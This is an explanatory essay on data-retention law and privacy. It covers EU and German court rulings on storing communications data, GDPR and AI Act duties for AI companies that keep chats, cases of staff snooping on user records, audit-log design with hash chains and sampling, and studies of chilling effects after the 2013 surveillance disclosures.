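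Lawyers call such an intrusion an interference, meaning a measure that limits a fundamental right. It is lawful only if it has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than the aim requires. Most of the European cases concern traffic data, which show who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. A 2006 EU directive required member states to make companies keep such data, along with the location of mobile phones, for six months to two years.

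### Germany's six-month store and the double door

Germany chose a six-month retention period, and more than 30,000 people filed complaints with its Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck the law down in March 2010, but its summary of the decision, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), explains that six months' storage could be constitutional if it remained an exception and had strict enough safeguards. Storage was easier to justify because many private companies held the data separately, so the state never had all of it at once.

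The German law failed because its safeguards were weak. Companies could relax security for commercial reasons, and the police could request data about almost any offence committed by phone or online. The court required a suspicion of serious crime based on specific facts, approval from a judge and, if the search was secret, notice to the person afterwards. It also wanted some calls excluded, such as those to anonymous crisis helplines.

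Judge Wilhelm Schluckebier argued in dissent that the serious intrusion comes when the authorities obtain and use the data, not while a phone company holds them securely. This is close to the argument for keeping AI logs behind strict access rules. The majority answered that storage already affects people, because stored data can be abused and because people cannot tell who is looking at their records and may feel watched.

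Two years later the same court ruled on subscriber data, such as the name behind a phone number. In 2008, German authorities made 4.2 million requests for such data, which led to 26.6 million retrievals from phone companies. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that a company's handing over of data and an authority's obtaining of them are separate interferences. It called its rule for exchanging data a "double door", because one legal provision must allow the company to release the name and another must allow the police to ask for it. The court upheld the duty to store subscriber data because a list of names and numbers reveals little about what anyone does.

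Germany's parliament rewrote the law, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of the new version too. In *Legal provisions on providing and obtaining information on subscriber data are unconstitutional* (2020), the court required both the provider's disclosure of data and the authority's retrieval of it to have their own threshold, normally a specific danger or an initial suspicion of a crime. An authority that wants the name behind a temporary internet address must also record its reasons so that someone can check the decision later.

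### The EU court rejects blanket storage

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared the 2006 directive invalid. It held that requiring companies to keep the data was an interference "in itself" and that access by the authorities was a further interference. The challenges came from an Irish campaign group, which sued over its mobile phone records, and from more than 11,000 applicants in Austrian cases.

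The directive affected almost everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime and people whose professions require secrecy. It set no limit on how many officials could see the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also let companies consider cost when choosing their security measures. However, the judges found that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy, which no public interest can override, because companies could not keep the content of communications. A law that made AI companies keep everyone's chats would not have this defence, because chats are content.

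The judgment listed so many faults that a government could hope to save its own law by fixing some of them. Sweden and the UK kept their laws. The day after the judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing the data, and the regulator later ordered it to resume. In the UK, the politician Tom Watson challenged a law that Parliament had rushed through in 2014.

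The CJEU (2016) considered storage and access separately. It held that a state may not order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. A state may order targeted storage if objective evidence links particular people or places to serious crime. Police may obtain stored data only to fight serious crime and, except in an emergency, only after a court or independent body has approved a reasoned request. They must tell the people affected once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

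French and Belgian cases then raised the question of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), the CJEU held that storing data is an interference whether or not anyone later uses it. Storage may deter people from communicating freely, especially whistleblowers and people who talk to lawyers, and the existence of a large store creates a risk of abuse. But the court allowed general storage in some circumstances.

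| What a state may order companies to store | Whose data | Permitted purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | National security | A serious threat that is real and present or foreseeable; a limited period; review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data | Particular groups or places | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Objective evidence; no longer than strictly necessary |
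| Internet (IP) addresses from which people connect | Everyone's | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Names and contact details | Everyone's | Any crime | No fixed time limit |
| Data a company already holds | Anyone whose data may shed light on a particular case | Serious crime, national security | A specified period; court review |

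The reason for storing data also limits later access to it. Police investigating a burglary cannot open records that companies stored because of a terrorist threat. The court later applied the same rule to murder investigations, because otherwise a state could use a security emergency to build the general crime database that EU law forbids.

### Why a prosecutor cannot approve access

The requirement for independent approval led to a dispute over who counts as independent. *Prokuratuur*, decided in March 2021, concerned an Estonian woman convicted of several thefts, using someone else's bank card and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the evidence came from phone records that investigators had obtained with a prosecutor's permission. Estonia argued that its prosecutors were required to act impartially and look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

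The CJEU held that a prosecutor's approval was not enough. Whoever approves access has to weigh the investigation's needs against the privacy of the person under investigation. A prosecutor directs the investigation and may later have to argue the case in court, and so has an interest in getting the records. The approver must be a third party with no role in the investigation and no stake in its result.

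A year later the CJEU applied this test to Ireland, in Graham Dwyer's civil case against the country's data retention law. A jury had convicted him of murder partly on phone evidence. Irish police officers had sent their requests for phone data to a chief superintendent, who was assisted by a police unit with some autonomy. The court ruled that this review was not independent, because the chief superintendent was a police officer. Being able to complain to a judge afterwards was not enough, because a later review cannot prevent an excessive search. In an urgent case, police may search first, but the independent review must follow within a short time.

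Under this test, an access warrant from a colleague is inadequate. The NSA officials who approved their own analysts' searches would have failed it.

The Irish judgment also contains the clearest statement that even full compliance with the access rules cannot limit or remedy the harm of general storage, because storage and access need separate justifications. In 2010, the German court had treated good access rules as part of what could make storage lawful, but the CJEU considers them only after the storage has been justified on other grounds.

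Germany had meanwhile passed a milder law, and its government hoped the shorter storage periods would make a difference. According to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, companies had to store phone and internet connection data for ten weeks and location data for four. The CJEU rejected this law too in September 2022, in a case brought by the internet provider SpaceNet and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary. The law firm Wiggin notes that the judges again held that safeguards on access did not justify the storage.

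The Dwyer case is also a good argument against the court's position. The victim disappeared in August 2012, and the murder investigation began only when a dog walker found her remains in September 2013. Police could not have ordered targeted storage of the killer's records in 2012 because they did not know there was a killer, and an order to preserve existing data in 2013 would have been useless if the companies had already deleted it. Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2024, but police in a future investigation might not have such records. The CJEU accepts that risk because the alternative is to store records of everyone's movements in case police later need them for a murder investigation.

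### IP addresses and the Hadopi ruling

In April 2024 the CJEU became more willing to allow storage if companies keep different kinds of data apart. The case concerned Hadopi, a French agency that acted against illegal downloading. Copyright organizations collected the IP addresses of people sharing films and music, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the subscribers' names. It warned those subscribers and could refer repeat offenders to a prosecutor.

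The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024) allowed states to order general storage of IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that the stored data do not permit precise conclusions about anyone's private life. In 2020 the court had required serious crime or a serious threat to security. To meet the privacy condition, providers must keep IP addresses, names, traffic data and location data in strictly separate systems, and an independent authority must regularly check the separation. Storage can therefore be justified partly by a reliable technical barrier between the data, but not by a rule about who may search a combined database.

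The court required an independent body to approve a request before the agency links the same person to downloaded works for a third time. It did not require approval for every request, because learning the name behind one address usually reveals little. But the titles of downloaded films can reveal someone's politics or sexuality, and each further download can reveal more.

An AI company could copy part of this design by storing names separately from conversations. It would work less well because the text itself can identify the writer, as with the 20 million ChatGPT logs.

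### What binds a company that chooses to store chats

All of these cases concern storage that states ordered. An AI company that chooses to keep its customers' chats does not have to pass the same tests. EU law forbids phone and messaging companies to store people's communications without consent, with some exceptions, but that rule probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. The main law for AI companies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data of people in the EU even if the company is elsewhere, as long as it offers them a service.

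The GDPR also separates storage from access. Its definition of "processing" lists storing data and consulting it as different operations. The regulation also requires companies to limit, by default, how long they store data and how many people can access it.

| Principle | What it requires | For a stored question about heart pills |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | A specific purpose, and no incompatible later use | A company that keeps it to detect poisoners cannot use it to advertise medicines |
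| Data minimisation | No more data than the purpose needs | If a risk score would be enough, the company should not keep the text |
| Storage limitation | Deletion or anonymization once the purpose no longer needs the data | A mistaken flag is a poor reason to keep it for two years |
| Security | Protection against unauthorized access and loss | Staff without a role in the review should be unable to open it |

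A Hungarian case shows that a good purpose does not justify keeping data indefinitely. In 2018 the internet provider Digi copied customers' details into a test database to repair a fault. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy, and about 18 months later an ethical hacker got into it and told the company. The CJEU ruled in 2022 that the testing could be compatible with Digi's original purpose of serving its customers, but that keeping the copy after the tests ended was unlawful.

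A company also needs a legal ground for each purpose. For safety monitoring, it would usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of the people in the data. For data about health, religion, sexuality and other sensitive subjects, the GDPR requires something more, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case against Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the stricter rule covers the whole set. A store of everyone's chats is bound to contain sensitive data, so the stricter rule could cover all of it, which may be the hardest objection for an AI company to answer.

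When a business customer such as an insurer uses a chatbot to summarize claims, it normally decides what happens to the claimants' data, and the AI company follows its instructions. But if the AI company keeps the text for its own safety monitoring, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes legally responsible for that use, even though the claimants may never have heard of the company.

A company may still have these duties after it removes names. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers. Such comments remain personal data for an organization that can match the codes to names, though they may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify who wrote them. An AI company whose reviewers see only account numbers is in the agency's position if another department can look up who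 holds the accounts.

The GDPR gives users a way to check on access by a company's own staff, though it does not require an outsider to approve that access. A man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that he was entitled to learn when and why staff had consulted it, but not normally their names. A ChatGPT or Claude user in the EU could use the same right to ask when and why anyone had opened a chat, and the company would need a reliable audit trail to answer.

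Regulators have said little about how long companies may keep chats for safety. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal ground and for failing to explain this properly. It also faulted the company for not reporting a March 2023 bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In 2025 the authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million over its legal grounds, privacy notice and lack of age checks. Neither decision settled whether a company may store every conversation to look for misuse. A serious breach of the GDPR's principles can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

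### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep more data, even though the GDPR pushes them to delete it. The requirement covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organization that uses the system. Both minimums apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

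These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act conflicts with data minimisation less than it seems to, because for most systems it does not require the log to contain everything a person typed. A recruitment system could record that version 3 gave applicant 4182 a score of 62 at 14:05, and that a manager overrode it, without keeping another copy of the applicant's CV. But if someone later complains of discrimination, an investigator may need the CV to find out why the score was so low. The employer would have to decide what to log before it knew what the complaints would be about.

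Under the AI Act, a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it could be misused. If a bank builds a loan-screening system on Claude, the six-month duty to keep logs applies to the system's provider and the bank, each for the logs it controls. It does not require Anthropic to keep all of its customers' traffic. The Act does not specify who may read most of these logs, but for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, it requires a record of who checked the results.

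### Would a closed 30-day store pass?

If an EU government ordered AI companies to store all their traffic for 30 days and barred staff from reading it by default, the order would almost certainly fail. The CJEU rejected Germany's four-week storage of location data, and chats reveal far more than location data does. The limits on staff access would not count in the order's favor until the government had justified the storage itself. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models is voluntary, so a regulator would judge it under the GDPR, and the result is harder to predict.

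The courts' reasons for distrusting blanket storage apply to a company too. Nearly all of the stored text comes from people who have done nothing suspicious. With a 30-day limit, each message is eventually deleted, but new messages keep replacing the old ones, so someone who sends 50 messages a day always has about 1,500 in storage.

Anthropic can answer that it is watching its own service for attacks carried out through it. A phone company that stores location data for the police is recording everyone's movements in case they help solve a crime somewhere else. Anthropic's data is much more closely linked to its purpose, because the stored requests may be the steps of the attack. The GDPR recognizes preventing fraud and protecting computer networks as legitimate interests. Targeted storage would be a poor substitute, for the same reason as in the Dwyer case. Nobody knows at the first request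 which customer will turn out to be an attacker.

The answer should probably depend on the customer. Keeping 30 days of text from an unknown buyer with a credit card is defensible, because it can expose misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's own copy is harder to defend as necessary when the customer is a well-known bank, because Anthropic now offers a system in which the bank keeps the text and software checks it there. Sensitive data would remain a problem in both cases unless the company had explicit consent or another ground that the GDPR accepts.

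Anthropic's published rules are weaker on purpose limitation, because since July they no longer reserve human review for potentially serious harm. The CJEU does not let police use data stored to counter a grave threat to pursue a lesser offence. A regulator could similarly reason that logs kept because of the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons should not be open to staff investigating a minor breach of the usage policy. The two-year retention period for flagged text has a similar weakness, because a classifier can trigger it by mistake. Anthropic could fix this by having a person confirm each flag within the original 30 days and deleting the text if nobody does, although reviewers would then read more users' chats.

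Anthropic's reviewers work for the company that wants the answer, just as the Irish chief superintendent worked for the police. The GDPR doesn't forbid this, but a company relying on its legitimate interests has to show that it has protected the people whose data it holds. Approval from someone outside the investigating team, recorded before anyone opens the text, would be good evidence of that.

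## Hospital and technology staff who looked without a reason

The EU's highest court requires police to get an independent official's approval before they see phone records, but a hospital cannot make a doctor wait for approval. The doctor may have only minutes to find out which drugs an unconscious patient takes, and the patient could die if the record is locked. Hospitals therefore give many employees access to records and look for abuse afterwards. Some technology companies have given their staff similar freedom without the same need for urgent access.

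### Why hospitals leave records open

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit record access to staff who need it for their jobs, according to *Minimum Necessary*, guidance from the US health department (HHS). The limit is loose in practice because a hospital may let staff open entire records for treatment and has wide discretion over who needs them, as HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* explains. Rules based on job title can keep a gardener out of psychiatric notes, but they don't stop a cardiologist from looking up his neighbour.

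The law relies on audits to catch the cardiologist. The federal rules in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* require a hospital to give each user a unique identity, have a procedure for emergencies, and run systems that "record and examine activity". They don't specify how much activity the hospital must examine. The health department has moved its target for finishing an overhaul of its security rules from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

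Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets staff open records in unforeseen emergencies that the normal rules don't cover. A doctor who tries to open the record of a patient in another department has to enter a reason, and the record opens as soon as she does. Even *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, which proposes a card that puts patients in control of their own data, includes such an override for people too ill to consent.

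Nobody can review these accesses afterwards if staff break the glass too often. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used this exception routinely. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. In Norway, 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patients' records by authorizing themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*.

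Rostad and Edsberg found that the few informative reasons could be used to identify routine tasks the normal rules had failed to allow. A hospital could then permit those tasks and make emergency access rare again. An AI company is better placed because its reviewers face far fewer emergencies. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in a quarter, or about two a day, which is few enough for someone to check every emergency reading.

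### An email on the night of the offence

Many hospitals keep logs that nobody reads. HIPAA Journal gives the example of an employee of the hospital group Beacon Health who looked at 1,200 patients' records without a work reason over three years.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested the effect of an immediate email warning. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them that night and did not contact the other 225. The email said that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation.

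| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The researchers base their figure of 95% effectiveness on the fall from 40% to 2%. Nearly all the repeat offenders looked up the same patient again, which suggests they were curious about a particular person, perhaps a relative or a colleague. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the email worked without visible punishment, though staff who received it had good reason to expect to be punished.

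The trial has several weaknesses. Its title calls it nonrandomized, but its methods section says the centre selected staff at random, and the registry entry copied in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* also lists it as randomized. If someone chose who received the email, the two groups might have differed from the start. The statistics section describes an unrelated comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs. Culbertson is the co-founder and chief executive of Protenus, the trial's lead sponsor, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

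These problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the result comes from one hospital and covers only second offences, so it doesn't show how many employees would be deterred from looking the first time. The software also needed an independent record of who was treating each patient, because it identified whom to warn by comparing each access with that record.

### Ring, Uber, Twitter and the NSA

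The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2023 that any employee or contractor of Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, could open customers' private videos. According to ABC30's *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video*, one man spent three months in 2017 watching thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems did not detect him, but a supervisor eventually noticed that he watched only "pretty girls", and Ring dismissed him.

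Ring then restricted access, but it still had no basic way to detect improper viewing, so it could not tell how many others had done the same. It agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos obtained before 2018, along with anything it had built from them.

Uber promised to monitor its staff and then largely stopped. In November 2014, journalists revealed an internal tool called "God View" that displayed riders' personal information. Uber replied that specialists were auditing staff access to accounts "on an ongoing basis". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, the monitoring system that Uber built that December could not handle its thousands of workers, and Uber abandoned it in about August 2015. For roughly the next six months, the company monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders such as its executives. If an employee looked up an ordinary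 rider, Uber would find out only if a colleague reported it.

New York fined Uber $20,000 over God View, which was about seven minutes of the company's 2015 revenue. Uber's later, stricter settlement with the FTC requires outside audits for 20 years, according to Keller and Heckman's *Uber Settles with FTC Over Allegations of False Privacy and Security Claims*.

Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees to look up the people behind accounts critical of the Saudi government, according to the Department of Justice. The men's jobs did not require access to users' private information, CBS News reported, so restricting access by role should have stopped them. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly opened more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, an average of more than 16 a day, which an alert based on volume alone could have exposed. Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf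 of Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that these included the account of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

The public learned the details in November 2019, when prosecutors unsealed a complaint. Prosecutors believed Alzabarah was in Saudi Arabia by then. A jury convicted the other man, Ahmad Abouammo, who had received a $42,000 watch and $200,000. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his obstruction conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but the ruling did not affect the foreign agent and fraud counts, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

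The NSA trained its staff in surveillance law, and some still spied on their partners. In September 2013 its inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. An audit found that a member of the military had searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Another employee listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years, until one of them told a government colleague that she suspected he was listening. Requiring another person's approval before each search would have made both abuses harder.

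### Few public cases at AI companies

Public cases of AI company staff snooping on users' chats seem to be few. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation concerns reviews OpenAI arranged, rather than an employee looking someone up for personal reasons.

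Other recent cases concern other kinds of secrets. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports departures over company rules that could cover much more than chats. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an alleged plan to record secretly at the company's headquarters, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff who had long argued that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain information about OpenAI's technology.

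These reports don't establish that anyone browsed users' conversations. But an AI company has strong commercial reasons to guard its own technology, so weak controls on that technology would suggest that its users' data may be poorly protected too. The short list of public cases isn't evidence that snooping is rare. Ring could not count its own cases, and a company that dismisses an employee for snooping may never tell the public.

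### A log with three entries

An investigator may need to find out whose records an employee opened, or who opened a particular record. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* lists both, along with failed logins, among the things an audit trail should show. At an AI company, each audit entry therefore needs the employee's identity, the account and conversation, the time, the stated reason, and the name of anyone who approved the access. It also needs to include what the employee did, because copying a conversation or asking a model to summarize it can matter more than glancing at it.

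Logging a user's identity is useless if people share a login. Until about September 2014, Uber let all its engineers and programs use a single key with full control over a large store of data on Amazon's cloud. A log would have shown the same key whoever was using it. In May 2014, an intruder got in with a copy of the key that an engineer had posted publicly, and Uber did not find out for four months.

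Engineers can make the log tamper-evident with a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. In a toy version, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the employee's number and the chat's number, and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
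|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 12 opens chat 45 | 7 × 0 + 12 + 45 = 57 | 57 |
| 2 | Employee 31 opens chat 88 | 7 × 57 + 31 + 88 = 518 | 18 |
| 3 | Employee 12 opens chat 67 | 7 × 18 + 12 + 67 = 205 | 05 |

Suppose employee 31 deletes entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the last entry now has to start from 57 and gets 7 × 57 + 12 + 67 = 478, which gives a fingerprint of 78. The log still has 05, so the auditor knows someone has changed it.

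The toy formula is easy to cheat, since "employee 32 opens chat 87" would give the same fingerprint as the real entry 2. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

Even a strong hash can't protect the log if employee 31 can rewrite all of it. He could delete entry 2, change the last fingerprint from 05 to 78 and leave a chain that still passes verification. If he had opened the last chat instead, he could just delete the final entry. The company therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone its staff cannot influence, such as an auditor or a customer. An auditor who held 05 would see that 78 was forged. Anthropic says reviewers cannot alter the log of their access to its strongest models' traffic, and an outside copy of the fingerprint would let customers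 check that claim.

The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about anyone's chats, so it is safe to share. But it proves only that someone changed the log, and the auditor would need a full copy to recover the missing entry. If the company sends a fingerprint once an hour, an employee can also erase entries made since the last fingerprint without being detected. *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* explores a more elaborate approach, storing hospital audit trails on a blockchain. It had to use synthetic data because real access logs are scarce. For a single AI company, sending regular fingerprints to an independent auditor would probably provide most of the protection at a much lower cost.

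### A false reason in a perfect log

Suppose a safety reviewer wants to know what his former wife has been telling a chatbot. He finds her question about heart pills, enters "possible poisoning" as his reason and reads the rest of her conversations. The audit trail correctly records his name, the time and the reason he entered, and the hash chain is intact. But the reason is false, and it looks like hundreds of genuine ones.

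A menu of standard reasons makes this worse, because Tom and an honest reviewer would pick the same item. The system needs to compare his reason with something he cannot write himself. It could check whether software had flagged the chat before he searched for it, and whether the company had assigned him the case. The medical centre's software did much the same when it compared each access with the patient's treatment team. Tom could still read the chat if a classifier had flagged it by mistake and the company had assigned him the case. A rule that reviewers must not review cases involving people they know would at least make his conduct a clear offence.

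Some misuse leaves no entry in the access log. Tom can photograph the screen or remember what he read. An engineer may open a backup that the log does not cover, and Uber kept database backups in readable text until at least November 2016. If Tom uses a colleague's unlocked computer, the entry will name the colleague instead.

### Checking two reads in every hundred

A company that cannot investigate every entry can check a random sample. If auditors check 2% of reads and recognize every improper one they see, each improper read has a 98% chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of 50 is:

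1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The result depends heavily on how often the employee offends and whether auditors can recognize a false reason.

| Improper reads | 2% checked, all recognized | 2% checked, half recognized | 10% checked, all recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 99% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | Over 99% |

Sampling works well against someone like Alzabarah, who looked at 6,000 accounts. A 2% check would have included about 120 of them, and his job gave him no plausible reason to look at any. Sampling does little against Tom, who needs to look only once. In the hospital trial, the 90 unwarned staff who reoffended averaged fewer than five improper accesses each, so a 2% sample would probably have missed any given one of these staff.

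If reviewers opened 10,000 chats a day, checking 2% of them would take only about 17 hours, at five minutes for each of the 200 cases. Checking everything would take about 100 people, and every chat an auditor opens is seen by one more person. Software can test every entry for a missing flag, an unassigned case or repeated visits to one account without showing anyone the text. People could then examine the mismatches and a random sample of the rest. The hospital trial suggests that the system should also email the employee about a mismatch the same night, which gives them a chance to explain it and lets anyone who looked without a reason know that it was noticed.

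### Approval for one task at a time

An audit doesn't protect the person whose chats Tom has already read. Just-in-time approval removes his standing permission, so he must request access when he needs it and loses it when the task is done. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes this arrangement for employees who review flagged prompts on its Azure cloud. Team managers approve each request, and the employee must use a secure access workstation, a locked-down computer reserved for sensitive work. For customers whose service runs in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

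Under such a system, the Ring employee would have had to ask his manager for access hundreds of times. But a manager who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and a manager under pressure to clear a backlog has a reason to approve them. The manager also lacks the independence that the EU court required in the Irish case. Sending requests to a separate privacy team would help, and splitting the decryption key between several people would make the team's approval harder to bypass.

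Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs show business customers what Google staff did with their data. Each entry gives the time, the resource, the action, the type of reason and the staff member's general location. A related service, Access Approval, lets customers refuse many access requests in advance. Customers can also check an entry marked as customer support against their own support tickets, which tests the stated reason better than Google could alone.

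Patients in some Nordic countries can check a log to see who has opened their health records. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, found that between 8% and 16% of mental health patients said someone had opened their records against their will. Some may have meant a threatening relative, and others may have seen an unfamiliar name in the log that belonged to a nurse with a good reason to look.

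A similar log for chatbot users would help Tom's former wife only if it named him. Google's entries don't name the employee, and the EU court ruled in the Finnish bank case that customers are not normally entitled to staff names. One good reason to withhold names is that a violent user could go looking for the reviewer who reported him. A company could instead let Tom's former wife ask whether a particular person had opened her chats, and have someone outside that person's team check the log and answer. It could delay the answer during a genuine investigation, so that a criminal couldn't use the same question to learn whether anyone was watching him.

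## What people stopped looking up after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

Someone might stop asking a chatbot about heart pills if they thought staff could read their chats, even if nobody ever did. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful behaviour because they think someone is watching. European judges count the feeling of being watched as a harm in itself, but it is hard to measure how much people hold back because there is no record of the questions they decide not to ask.

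The best-known attempts to measure how surveillance affects what people look up use Snowden's leaks of June 2013, which exposed the NSA's phone records programme and its collection of internet data from companies such as Google. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might see what they read online, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after.

### Visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism

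In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

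Comparing averages cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June estimates the immediate effect, and the change in slope shows whether it lasted. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had caused huge jumps in its readership.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
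|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | Down 24% | From growth of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000 |
| The 30 of these that raised most privacy concern | Down 26% | From rising to falling |
| Domestic security agencies | Down 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | Down 2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Continued to rise |

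Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that June, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the fall to surveillance. His comparison with the security articles is weaker than it looks, because a statistically significant fall of 26% and a non-significant fall of 19% may not differ from each other. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the falls became 25% and 7%, and this wider gap better supports his case.

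### Google searches for bombs and eating disorders

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. Tucker describes an early version of the study in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. They tracked 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. They also asked people to rate how much trouble each term might cause with the government, or how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out about the search. US searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%.

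In other countries, people also searched less for personal subjects such as "eating disorder". This decline matters more for chatbots than the fall in terrorism searches, because someone with an eating disorder has little reason to fear the NSA. In a review of earlier studies in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues report that the 2017 version of the research covered 41 countries and again found fewer searches for both personal and terrorism-related subjects.

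People may react the same way to companies. After Google changed its privacy policy in 2012, making searches less anonymous, sensitive searches fell by an estimated 3–7% compared with other searches. Health searches fell most, but the effect lasted only a month or two.

### The Boston bombing and other explanations

Wikipedia's owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, sued the NSA and hired Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired a statistician to respond to him. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that visits to the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. They were already falling in May, before the disclosures, so the disclosures could not have caused that fall.

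A made-up example shows how much a news event can distort Penney's method. Suppose an article gets 100 views every month, except that a bombing raises the count to 140 in April and 120 in May. Nothing happens in June, and the count returns to 100. A straight line through the 17 months before June would predict 113 views for that month, so the method would report a sudden drop of 12%.

Penney (2019), *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, replied that a break in June fitted the data better than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 tests. Salzberg answered that a third of the tests were duplicates, because Penney had run the same model on totals and on averages, and that none accounted for the news. Penney also showed that views of the most privacy-sensitive articles had fallen after June, but those articles included "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", which people would look up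 after a bombing and then lose interest in.

The evidence for a lasting effect is even weaker. Penney's figures left out visits from phones, which grew from about 12% of Wikipedia's traffic to 32% during the study. If total readership had stayed the same, that shift alone would have cut the visits he counted by 23%. Salzberg made a rough correction for phones and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels. He also argued that Penney should have allowed for the summer, when students use Wikipedia less.

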